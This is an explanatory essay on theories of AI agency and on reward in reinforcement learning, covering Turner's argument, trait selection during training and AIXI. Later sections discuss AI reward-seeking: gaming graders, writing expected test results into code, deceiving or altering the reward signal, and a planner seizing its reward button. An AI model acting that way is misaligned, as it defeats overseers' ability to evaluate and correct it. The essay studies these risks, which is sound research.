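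Philosophers discuss a more extreme version of this case, in which a perfect replica of an adult human, "Swampman", assembles itself in a swamp by pure chance. Swampman has no history of learning, so Butlin's theory implies that he is not an agent at first, and Butlin accepts this. This conclusion seems wrong if the purpose of calling something an agent is to predict it or explain how it works, since Swampman would avoid a closed road just as the original person would. It is easier to accept if agency is a matter of standards, because it is at least debatable whether a machine that formed by accident can make a mistake when neither design nor learning gave it anything to get right.

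Butlin argues that theories that look only at present causes would struggle to distinguish AlexNet from DQN. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, yet they produce their outputs for very different reasons. This objection holds against a theory that requires deliberation on the spot, but one could also examine the present system by looking inside the network for a representation of where a move leads, or by changing the game and seeing how the policy responds. For a safety researcher, that evidence would apply equally to DQN and its copy. Training history would still be useful when nobody can interpret the network, because a policy shaped by long-run reward is more likely to contain planning than one that learned to label pictures.

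### Where a "later input" begins

Applying Butlin's test also requires deciding what counts as an input. Suppose reinforcement learning trains a language model to answer questions without tools, with one reward at the end. If each token is an output, every token the model writes becomes part of its next input, and the reward depends on the whole sequence. The training then resembles Monte Carlo control, and the model passes the test. If the whole answer is one output, the task ends when the model responds, so there is no later input. The model is then like a bandit learner and fails the test.

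In the simplest form of training, the two descriptions even give the same adjustments to the weights. Since the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, its logarithm is a sum, and

$$\hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \hat{A}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The left side is the adjustment for a whole answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and the right side is the sum of the adjustments for its *L* tokens. *Â* is again how much better the answer scored than comparable ones. The same machine with the same history receives two different judgments.

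Butlin could reply that these verdicts are about different systems. The network that computes one token at a time receives its earlier tokens as input, while the system made up of the network and the software that feeds those tokens back receives only the question. Once we say which system we mean, whether its outputs affect its inputs is a physical fact. This reply is reasonable, but it oddly implies that the network would be an agent while the complete chatbot containing it would not.

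Butlin has to make a similar choice about translation programs that use beam search, which extends several partial sentences at once and compares the probabilities of complete ones. Such a program seems to choose early words in light of later ones. Butlin says it isn't an agent because its outputs are whole sentences, which it doesn't select for their effects on future inputs. If each word were treated as an output, whether the program is an agent would at least be an open question.

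A model that learned to use a search engine is a clearer case. Its queries affect which documents it receives, and those documents come from outside both the network and the software that runs it. They would stop counting as input only if the boundary were drawn around the search engine as well. If training rewards the final answer, the model can learn to issue queries to get the documents they return, which is the kind of sensitivity Butlin requires.

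Bandit problems raise the issue of memory. Suppose one lever always pays 0.6, and an untested lever pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. A player with ten pulls who stays with the known lever gets 6. A player who tries the untested lever first, then keeps whichever is better, gets 10 half the time and 5.4 the other half, for an average of 7.7. The first pull has an expected payoff of 0.5, less than the known lever's 0.6, so the player makes it for the information.

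Butlin holds that bandit learners are not "generally" agents, because their outputs don't change the state of the environment. But if a designer includes the record of past payoffs in the state, each pull of a lever can change the next input. A simple program that averages payoffs and always picks the highest average still wouldn't be an agent, because its learning doesn't account for the value of exploring. But a network trained by reinforcement learning on thousands of two-lever bandit problems, with the record as input, could learn to test the unknown lever first. It would then meet Butlin's requirements even though each task it faced was a bandit problem, and the word "generally" allows for this exception.

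### Acting for a reason

Many of the systems that pass Butlin's test do nothing that resembles weighing options. But in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that those that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures are capable of something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons.

Two versions of the can-collecting robot illustrate the difference. One stores only value estimates, which on a low battery are 2.5 for recharging and 1.875 for searching. The other stores what it has learned about the office, including that searching on a low battery ends in a rescue half the time and that a rescue carries a 3-point penalty, and it calculates the better option when it needs to. Both recharge, but only the second robot represents and uses the risk of a rescue, which is a reason to recharge. If an engineer changes the stored penalty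 to 0, the second robot can recalculate and start searching at once. The first would need enough new experience to revise its estimates.

Philosophers widely accept that people typically perform intentional actions for reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, so Butlin's claim would bring these systems closer to human agency. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, objects that Butlin's standard is too low. When the brain controls a hand, it performs calculations that the person can neither reflect on nor consciously experience. If representing outcomes and choosing accordingly were sufficient, those calculations might count as acting for reasons too. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine flexibly and revise in light of evidence, and can also consider its reasons as reasons and endorse or reject them. The second robot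 has what psychologists call goal-directed control, as opposed to habit, but it does not evaluate whether avoiding rescues is a good reason to recharge.

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, proposes that the essential property of all agency is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions, which means representing what would happen if one acted differently. This is similar to the second robot's ability. The definition allows for both natural and artificial agents. It distinguishes the robots more sharply than Butlin does, since Butlin counts both as agents and claims only that the second can act for reasons.

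It also seems to reverse one of Butlin's verdicts, because a planner with a supplied model can represent the result of every available action, but Butlin excludes it for having learned nothing. DQN estimates how many points each available move would eventually bring, including the moves it doesn't make, but it doesn't represent what would happen on the screen. Its estimate for each move is a single number, and whether that counts as a model of the outcome depends on how much detail the definition requires.

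### Agency in degrees

Dung's own account avoids a single dividing line. It rates systems on five dimensions, most of which correspond to something that an existing theory treats as central:

| Dimension | What raises the rating | Has some | Has little or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Reliably seeking certain states, so that attributing a goal helps predict the system | Chess program | Pocket calculator |
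| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt and relying on what it has learned | Game-playing program | Chatbot waiting for a question |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Robot that works unaided | Language model that only outputs text |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to later payoffs, over longer periods | Reinforcement learning system | Bacterium |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and reflecting on one's reasons | Human | Bacterium |

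A system needs some goal-directedness to rate positively on any of the other dimensions, but it can otherwise rate high on one and low on another. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only by moving the eyes, has very little efficacy but is otherwise as much an agent as anyone else. Dung would say without qualification that one system has more agency than another only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one, so many pairs of systems have no overall ranking.

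Dung wants the account to be neutral about origins, so that evolution, training or deliberate design could each produce an agent. DQN and its supervised copy should then rate equally for goal-directedness, because the same attributions predict the behavior of both. But the account isn't completely neutral, since Dung follows Butlin in holding that behavior suited to later rewards counts toward planning only if the system learned it. Hardwired behavior, on this view, isn't flexible enough. The copy learned its moves, but by imitation, so it is unclear how it should rate.

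On the least demanding dimension, Dung is more generous than Butlin, and says that attributing the goal of accurate text prediction is the best way to predict large language models. That would make even a model trained only on text minimally goal-directed. The other proposals mostly disagree with this and with one another:

| System | The reviewer: learns models and plans with them | Butlin: history of instrumental learning | Davoody Beni: models what its actions would lead to |
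|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen DQN | Only if it can still learn while running | Yes | Unclear |
| Supervised copy of DQN | Only if it can still learn while running | No | Unclear |
| Planner with a supplied model | No | No | Apparently yes |
| Language model trained only on text | Only if it learns and plans within its context | No | Only if it models the effects of its own words |

The proposals can give different answers even when people agree on how these systems work. The planner looks ahead but has learned nothing, and the answer depends on which of these facts matters more under each proposal. Some entries cannot be settled without more evidence, particularly those for language models, whose internal workings are much harder to describe than a planner's.

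A rating on Dung's dimensions conveys more of these facts than a yes-or-no answer. The rating can change without reinforcement learning when engineers connect the same model to new equipment. For example, a language model that can type commands into a computer has more efficacy than one whose text a person must read and act on, even if their weights are identical.

Shea's *Representation and Agency*, published in April 2026, proposes adding a coherence requirement to such accounts. People at a buffet may want both to eat a great deal and to keep their friends' respect. If they weigh these goals in a fairly stable way, they can make progress on both, but if the balance shifts from minute to minute, each action may undo the last. Theories that attribute goals on the basis of behavior already require some coherence, since a system that constantly undermined itself would show no pattern to explain.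 Theories that attribute goals on the basis of internal representations don't, because a system could represent two goals and have excellent methods for pursuing each, but have no way to settle conflicts between them. Shea argues that this problem grows as a system's ways of choosing actions become more complex. The can-collecting robot avoids it because its designer combined cans and rescues into one number.

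## Reward as a definition of the task and as a training signal

The can-collecting robot's reward, a number that combines cans and rescues, has two uses. It defines the task, because a policy that earns more reward counts as better. It is also the training signal that the learning algorithm uses to work out how to change the policy. A policy can be judged and trained by the reward without having the reward as its goal.

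### Whose goals the reward describes

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto give the most general form of reward as a definition of the task, which they call the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. This leaves open whether the goals belong to the designer, who picks a reward to get something useful done, or to the system that learns from it.

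Bowling, Martin, Abel and Dabney (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what goals have to be like for the hypothesis to hold. They represent goals as preferences between prospects, such as an even chance of one history of actions and observations or another. Four of their conditions come from the standard theory of rational choice under risk:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
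- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Sensible goals can break these conditions. Suppose the robot's owner wants as many cans as possible but won't accept more than a 5% chance of a rescue on any day. The owner then prefers a plan that brings in five cans with no risk to one that brings in ten cans with an 8% chance of a rescue. Now suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the robot goes out. The riskier plan averages five cans with a 4% chance of a rescue, the safe plan averages 2.5 cans, and the owner prefers the riskier one. Adding the same coin toss to both plans has reversed the owner's preference,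 which independence rules out. An owner who wouldn't accept any chance of injuring someone for any number of cans violates continuity.

The fifth condition concerns time. Let *t* be one event, such as collecting a can, and let *A* and *B* be two ways the rest of the day could go. If *t*·*A* means the event followed by *A*, and ∼ means "exactly as good as", the condition is

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}B \ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}A$$

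When later rewards count in full (γ = 1), a fair coin decides between *A* and *B*, and it must not matter whether the extra event comes before *A* or before *B*.

An owner who wants cans from as many floors as possible violates this condition. Suppose the owner counts one point for each floor covered. Let the event be collecting a can on floor 1, *A* be collecting another can there, and *B* be collecting one on floor 2. If the event comes before *A*, the owner gets one point whichever way the coin lands. If it comes before *B*, the owner gets two points or one, for an average of 1.5. No choice of γ removes the difference. A designer can get around the problem by including the floors already covered in what the RL agent observes. A reward of 1 for the first can on each floor and 0 for the rest then expresses the goal. Whether a reward function can express a goal therefore depends partly on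 what information the designer sends across the boundary.

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there is a score *u* that ranks prospects in the preferred order and breaks down step by step:

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here *h* is the rest of the history and *r*(*t*) is the reward for the event. This is the ordinary return, except that the discount γ can differ between events.

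The theorem applies to anyone's preferences. It gives the conditions under which some reward function captures what the owner wants. If the robot has preferences of its own that meet the same conditions, some reward function describes them too, but it may not be the one engineers used in training. For example, a robot that learned to head for the kitchen because every can in training was there might have preferences that meet the conditions and are described by a reward of 1 for reaching the kitchen. The theorem doesn't connect the owner's reward function to the robot's, so any connection has to come from training.

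### How reward changes a policy

Reward is used most directly as a training signal in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes most reinforcement learning algorithms used on large language models. The simplest is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992.

Take a task with a single decision. The policy has adjustable weights θ and chooses action *a* with probability π(*a*), which earns a reward *r*(*a*). Its expected reward is

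$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)$$

To increase *J*, the algorithm needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises it fastest. The weights affect the probabilities but not the rewards, so

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_a r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, r(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)$$

The second step uses the fact that the gradient of log π is the gradient of π divided by π. The final sum is an average over the actions the policy itself takes, which means the algorithm can estimate it by letting the policy act. After an action *A* that earns reward *R*, the update is

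$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(A)$$

The learning rate α sets the overall step size. The gradient gives the change to the weights that makes *A* more likely, and the reward multiplies that change.

Suppose the two actions are "left" and "right", each with its own weight, and the probability of going left is

$$\pi(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{\theta_L}}{e^{\theta_L} + e^{\theta_R}}$$

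Both weights start at 0, so the policy is equally likely to go left or right. When it goes left, the gradient of log π(left) is 0.5 for the left weight and −0.5 for the right weight. With a learning rate of 1 and a reward of 1, the new weights are also 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of going left rises from 0.50 to 0.73. A reward of 2 doubles the change in the weights and raises the probability to 0.88. A reward of 0 leaves it at 0.50, and a reward of −1 lowers it to 0.27.

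Like the can-collecting robot's table, the policy never received the reward as an input. The learning algorithm used the reward in one multiplication to update the policy's two weights, then discarded it. The reward cannot be reconstructed from the new weights, because a reward of −1 for going right would have produced the same ones. Some designs do give the policy its past rewards as an observation, but the update does not require this.

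The effect of a reward also depends on what the algorithm compares it with. Practical methods usually subtract a baseline from the reward, which reduces random variation in the updates without changing their average. For language models, a common baseline is the average score of several answers to the same question. If one of four answers is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the correct answer is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. If all four are correct, every difference is 0, so the rewards produce no update.

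In a task with many steps, the algorithm scales the update for each action by the return that followed it. Pointless actions in a successful run become more likely along with the useful ones, and this averages out only if the pointless ones appear equally often in failed runs. An action the policy never takes gets no update, however much reward it would have earned.

The update comes from the gradient of expected reward, so the learning algorithm optimizes reward, and training optimizes the policy for reward. The claim that the policy itself optimizes for reward goes further, because it describes how the policy selects actions.

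### Turner's case against reward as the target

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that much of the field confuses these claims, and quotes its standard works as evidence. Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (1996), describe the agent's job as finding the policy that yields the most reinforcement over the long run. Dayan and Niv, in *Reinforcement learning: The Good, The Bad and The Ugly* (2008), write that "animals learn to choose actions to obtain rewards and avoid punishments". Turner thinks such passages often reflect a mistaken belief, not just loose wording.

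The line from the 1996 survey is easier to defend than Turner suggests. There, "agent" means the learner, whose job is to find a policy, and REINFORCE does search for policies with high expected reward. A reader goes wrong only by attributing the learner's job to the policy it finds. Dayan and Niv's statement goes further because it is about the purpose for which animals choose their actions.

Turner's argument contains three claims. The essay lists only the second and third, and Turner later wrote that the first deserved separate mention.

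The first claim is that the definition of reward does not make it a trained system's target. The left-or-right policy supports this, since it is a pair of weights and nothing in it represents reward. Anyone who says that a policy pursues reward therefore needs evidence about that policy. Critics have mostly not disputed this claim, but some have disputed why people were confused. They replied that AI safety researchers had known for years that rewards act as multipliers in policy-gradient training, and that the confusion came from similar phrases such as "optimized for", "optimal for" and "optimizing for".

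The second claim is that reward functions don't express goals. *Reward is not the optimization target* describes them as reinforcement schedules, which strengthen some ways of thinking and weaken others. It cites reward shaping, which adds rewards to make a task easier to learn, as the most prominent case that doesn't fit the usual view. The step-by-step rewards that Reddy and colleagues gave their simulated glider, instead of a reward for height gained, served the same purpose.

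Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Over a whole run, these additions cancel except for the starting state's number, which is the same for every policy. With Φ set to the can-collecting robot's state values of 5 and 2.5, and with γ = 0.5, the average rewards become:

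| State | Action | Original average reward | Average reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | 3 | 0 |
| high | wait | 1 | −1.5 |
| low | search | 0 | −0.625 |
| low | wait | 1 | −0.25 |
| low | recharge | 0 | 0 |

Both columns make "search when high, recharge when low" the best policy. The second column is much easier to learn from, because the best action in each state also has the highest immediate reward. But it misrepresents what the owner cares about, because it gives a search that collects three cans the same reward as a trip to the charger.

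This shows that individual rewards need not measure how good anything is. But the reward function as a whole still ranks policies in the order the owner prefers, so Turner's second claim is too strong if it means that reward functions never express goals. Bowling and colleagues' theorem gives the conditions under which a reward function can express a goal. Turner's essay makes the more limited claim that treating reward as a measure of relative worth is "usually inappropriate". That fits engineering practice, since engineers often choose a reward by trying several and keeping the one that trains well.

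### Would trained systems pursue the signal?

The third claim is a prediction that trained systems will not mainly pursue the reward signal. It concerns what *Reward is not the optimization target* calls a reward optimizer, a system that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Such a system needn't represent reward explicitly. A note Turner added in 2023 limits the essay's scope to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

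The argument relies largely on an example in which a person trains a robot to put trash in a can, pressing a button to deliver reward when it succeeds. Each reward leads to an update that strengthens the computations that led to success, which probably concern trash, the can and the robot's arm. Suppose the robot later learns what the button does. If it pressed the button, the resulting update would make it more likely to do so again. But the robot has no reason to want that, because training has strengthened its tendency to deal with trash and never a tendency to seek updates.

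Turner gives two answers to the common objection that training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, so it should eventually produce systems that aim at reward. First, selecting for something doesn't guarantee a system that aims at it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet it produced animals that care about food, sex and offspring instead of genetic fitness. Second, selection doesn't favor reward-seeking over other goals that earn the same reward in training. If the robot gets a reward exactly when the trash goes into the can, selecting for reward equally selects for putting trash in the can. If the can is the only red object in the room, it also selects for reaching red objects.

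The second answer holds only if reward and success always coincide in training. Graders make mistakes and will reward some runs in which the task wasn't done. If the person at the button also rewards the robot for hiding trash under a rug, a robot that aims to please whoever holds the button will outscore one that aims to get the trash into the can. Even then, a third robot that aims only to make rooms look clean would score as well as the first.

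Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the highest return, but *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that their conditions fail outside small problems. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps an estimate for every state and repeatedly passes high values back to the states that lead to them. If taking a drug on the other side of the world had an enormous reward, that value would eventually reach a person's present location, and the resulting policy would be to travel there. Real learners don't necessarily end up with such a policy, because they learn from what they have tried, and they can't try everything. For example, a robot that had to try every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

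Turner adds that a capable system would often have a reason to avoid the button. A system that wants the trash put away can foresee that pressing the button repeatedly would change what it wants, and that less trash would then get put away. Turner thinks most people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason. The argument depends on the system developing some other goal first, an assumption that was easier to make in 2022, when the typical example was a robot that started out knowing nothing.

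Turner did not rule out reward-seeking. He took the fact that some people strongly value reward as the best evidence that trained systems could too, and he expected intelligent systems to have weaker, secondary values about reward.

### Planners and well-read models

Many systems use predicted reward to choose actions. DQN picks the action with the highest estimated return, and a robot that stores the penalty for being rescued plans ahead to avoid it. A policy trained with policy gradients doesn't need such a prediction, but these systems have one built in. They were also among the most impressive of the 2010s, which helps explain why researchers at the time expected advanced AI to maximize reward.

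Turner and a critic disagreed about whether AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, pursues reward. The program searches through possible continuations of a game, using a neural network to estimate which positions lead to a win. Turner held that most of its strength does not come from searching on the reward itself, so it might be pursuing something that went along with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces. The critic answered that the network is only a shortcut, because with enough search the program reaches the actual ends of games and corrects the network's mistakes. On this view, it pursues only the reward for winning. As evidence, the critic noted that programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead to make victory more certain, since the reward depends only on winning, whatever the margin.

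The sacrifices are good evidence that the program doesn't value pieces or territory for their own sake. They can't show whether it pursues victory or the reward number, because the two always coincide within the game. Any planner also relies on its own stored estimate of reward, so if someone changed the real reward but not the estimate, it would keep planning for the old reward until learning corrected the estimate. "Pursues reward" could therefore mean pursuing what the estimate recommends or pursuing whatever number actually arrives.

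Language models raise a different problem for Turner's prediction. One argument for it was that reward-seeking could become a system's main goal only if it formed early in training, when the system has not yet learned anything about reward. But a language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning, graders and AI systems that chase reward before its own reinforcement learning begins. It may therefore produce reasoning such as "the grader will probably check the format", and if that reasoning leads to high scores, the update will strengthen it. Turner acknowledged in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analyzed this case. He now concedes that it undermines the argument, and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022.

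Turner gives two other reasons for the change. Training data contains many stories in which clever AIs pursue reward, and models may imitate the stereotype once they identify themselves as clever AIs. It would also be easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer on its own. Turner would count this prediction as wrong if a system, without instructions or examples telling it to maximize reward, chose reward over finishing the task more than 70% of the time in a wide range of settings and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering the reward function or deceiving whoever assigns the reward.

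That last requirement is absent from the original definition of a reward optimizer. A model that worked out what its grader rewarded and produced exactly that, regardless of the user's request, would be choosing reward over the task. But if it never tampered with or deceived the grader, it would not contradict Turner's prediction, which could therefore hold even if reward-seeking in the broader sense became common. Evidence on this broader reward-seeking is mixed so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning can increase it, while *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) found no such effect in another model.

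Turner also distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution. A coding model may write the expected test results directly into its program because it is aiming at the reward, or because similar shortcuts worked before. Even if it writes "to get a higher reward, I should do this", it could value reward, want reward for some other purpose, mean only "to do this well", or be repeating how AI systems talk in its training data.

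### How a trait spreads during training

In 2022, Turner wrote that he knew of no detailed account of how training would produce a system that mainly pursues reward, and asked for one. Several researchers have since tried to develop such an account mathematically. They ask why any trait, such as flattery or reasoning about the grader, becomes more common during reinforcement learning.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive an answer that biologists already had. Let *s* be a score for how strongly an answer shows some trait, *T* the average score, and ω the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. If the step creates no answers that were previously impossible, then

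$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

This is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The first term is the covariance between the trait and the growth in an answer's probability. The second term accounts for changes in a given answer's score on that trait. It is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, because the same answer gets the same score whichever version of the model wrote it.

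Suppose a model answers questions that come with a hint from the user, and its answers fall into four groups:

| Answer | Probability before | Factor ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, follows the hint | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 |
| Correct, ignores the hint | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, follows the hint | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Wrong, ignores the hint | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |

The training step favors correct answers whether or not they follow the hint. Even so, the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 0.50 to 0.56, and the covariance is 0.06. If the four groups had been equally common at the start, the share would have stayed the same.

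Soubki and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a language model with half a billion weights. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether its own answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were right varied across runs from 10% to 90%. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. Adding up the estimated covariances over training closely reproduced the measured change.

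The close match supports a theory less than it seems to, because the Price equation is an identity that holds whenever its terms are measured correctly. It can't be used to predict which traits will go along with reward. In the hint experiment, the trait itself helped earn reward, since a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by copying a suggestion that is right 90% of the time. That differs from pure hitchhiking, in which a trait spreads without contributing anything. Soubki and colleagues simulated pure hitchhiking with a small table of 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. A trait with no effect on reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. It could not spread if none of the available actions showed it.

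Reward-seeking fits the same description if the trait is "reasons about what the grader wants". It will spread if runs that contain such reasoning score better than runs that don't. The left-or-right policy shows how quickly. Let "left" now stand for reasoning about the grader, with probability *p*, and "right" for going straight to the task. Averaged over both possibilities, one REINFORCE update changes the log-odds of "left", which is log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], by

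$$2\alpha\, p(1-p)\,(r_L - r_R)$$

where the last bracket is the difference in average reward. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when both are equally common, but only about 0.001 when one run in a thousand reasons about the grader. A rare habit therefore spreads about 250 times more slowly at first, even if it is just as advantageous. In the meantime, the model may get so good at the task by direct means that the advantage disappears.

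### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* presents a toy model of this race. Every run either contains reward-seeking reasoning or relies on "local" skill at the particular task. Both approaches can reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more often it is used. In a single environment (one type of task), reward-seeking can win because it starts out more effective and the local skill improves slowly, or because it improves quickly enough to catch up. Otherwise the local skill wins, and the trained model scores well without reasoning about reward.

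Training in more environments can favor reward-seeking, because what the model learns in one can carry over to others. Suppose that each update toward reward-seeking in one environment has a tenth of its effect in every other. Training in 101 environments at once then makes reward-seeking spread 11 times as fast as training in one. A trick that works in only one environment gains nothing from the other 100. *Physics of RL* finds that even a very small initial tendency toward reward-seeking can come to dominate if there are enough environments. A plot of the number of environments needed against the initial tendency is nearly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Simulations in which environments varied in difficulty and similarity gave the same general result.

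Turner had made the same point informally in 2022. Learning to solve mazes and write sonnets might both strengthen a system's reward-related thinking, while only learning to solve mazes strengthens its skill at mazes. *Reward is not the optimization target* added that broad training selects just as strongly for systems that simply do each of the rewarded activities.

The result assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and that it carries over between environments at least as well as direct skill. Neither assumption is obvious. In a discussion of the model, one commenter argued that reward-seeking might depend on local skill. Knowing that the grader rewards correct proofs doesn't help an AI that can't write one, so training might improve its proofs and drop the extra reasoning about the grader. The model also assumes that improving at one approach doesn't help with the other,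 which *Physics of RL* calls probably unrealistic. If local skill also helped reward-seeking runs, reward-seeking would win more easily.

Another commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over between tasks, and nobody would call it reward-seeking. A trait's usefulness across many tasks explains why it spreads but does not show that it concerns reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a related argument that reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that would all do as well as possible in training, and that there is no particular reason to expect it to emerge rather than the others.

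*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler et al., Apollo Research, 2026) seeks to replace such qualitative arguments with measurements. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the paper tests it on several training pipelines and models. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

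Variety could have this effect even without extra computation. If a company doubles the number of environments without training for longer, each environment gets half as many runs. A skill useful in only one environment then gets half as much practice, while a strategy useful in all of them gets as much as before. AI companies now train models on coding, mathematics, web searches and office work together, which is the kind of variety the hypothesis is about.

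Working out what the user wants and doing it is also a strategy that applies everywhere. When graders reward exactly what users want, it scores as well as working out what the grader rewards, and variety alone favors neither strategy. When a grader rewards an answer that only looks right, or penalizes an honest admission of failure, the strategy aimed at the grader scores higher. The outcome of varied training therefore depends on how often graders make such mistakes and whether the model can predict them.

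## Whether the reward calculation lies inside or outside the system

Graders make mistakes on their own, but the system they grade may also be able to influence them. A grader is a program on a computer or a person, and a machine that acts in the world could in principle affect either. Sutton and Barto's rule that an RL agent must not be able to set its reward at will describes a well-posed task, which a physical machine's situation may not satisfy.

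The rule also allows the agent to influence the reward, as long as it can't control it arbitrarily. For example, if the program that counts cans runs on a computer in the same office, the can-collecting robot's actions might affect that program, just as they affect the battery.

### A learner outside its world

AIXI, an idealized learner devised by computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is an extreme version of the two-part picture. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) models the agent and the environment as two computers that communicate through two shared tapes. The agent writes its actions on one, and the environment writes observations and rewards on the other. Each computer also has a work tape that the other cannot access. The two sides are symmetrical except that only the environment sends rewards. Hutter chose this arrangement because people will eventually be part of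 the environment, and they want to tell the agent what is good rather than the reverse.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It considers every program *q* that would have produced its observations and rewards so far, and gives a program that is ℓ(*q*) bits long a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ(*q*). If only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 12, the shorter gets four times the weight, so their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. At step *k*, AIXI chooses the action with the highest expected total reward up to some final step *m*:

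$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

*U* is a computer that runs *q* on AIXI's actions, and *o* and *r* are the resulting observations and rewards. The last sum adds up the weights of the programs that would produce them. The alternating maximums and sums represent choosing the best action at each step and averaging over the possible responses. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly.

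*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. Nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, just as nothing in a video game can rewrite the player's brain.

This separation protects AIXI's own calculations but not its reward. AIXI cannot write on the environment's private tape, but its actions are the environment's input, so they can change anything the environment computes from them, including later rewards. The formula does not distinguish a reward for collecting a can from a reward for altering the can counter.

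### A learner inside its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who is playing a video game, with Emmy, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Alexei can hold the entire game in his mind and work out what each button would do without thinking about himself. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same kind of material as everything around her, and her own choice is also a fact about that world.

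This makes even simple choices hard to formalize. Suppose Emmy can take $5 or $10 and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. The usual formula for the probability of some result if she takes the $5 divides by the probability that she takes it. That probability is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. If a second robot runs the same program in the same situation, Emmy might also think that she controls both robots' choices or only her own, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

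Several researchers have tried to build versions of AIXI that are part of their own environment. Wyeth and Hutter studied one that predicts its own actions the same way it predicts observations and rewards. They proved that this learner can fail in an environment that returns each action, a 0 or a 1, as the reward. The proof assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the learner's own choices would ever cause the failure. A standard adjustment to the probabilities lets the learner learn any deterministic environment. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further and treated the agent as only a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this model assumes enough to be a useful theory.

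### Two ways to use a reward function

Demski and Garrabrant imagine that AIXI's programmers press a reward button whenever AIXI does something they like. A planner that maximizes reward would have a reason to take control of the button, because this could earn more reward than doing what the programmers want.

This incentive remains when the reward calculation moves inside the machine. If the programmers replaced the button with a built-in box that evaluates events and issues rewards, a planner seeking high numbers from the box would have the same reason to influence it. The result changes if the planner instead uses the current box to score each plan's predicted outcome. Any plan to alter the box would then be scored by the box as it is now, and the alteration would not in itself earn a high score.

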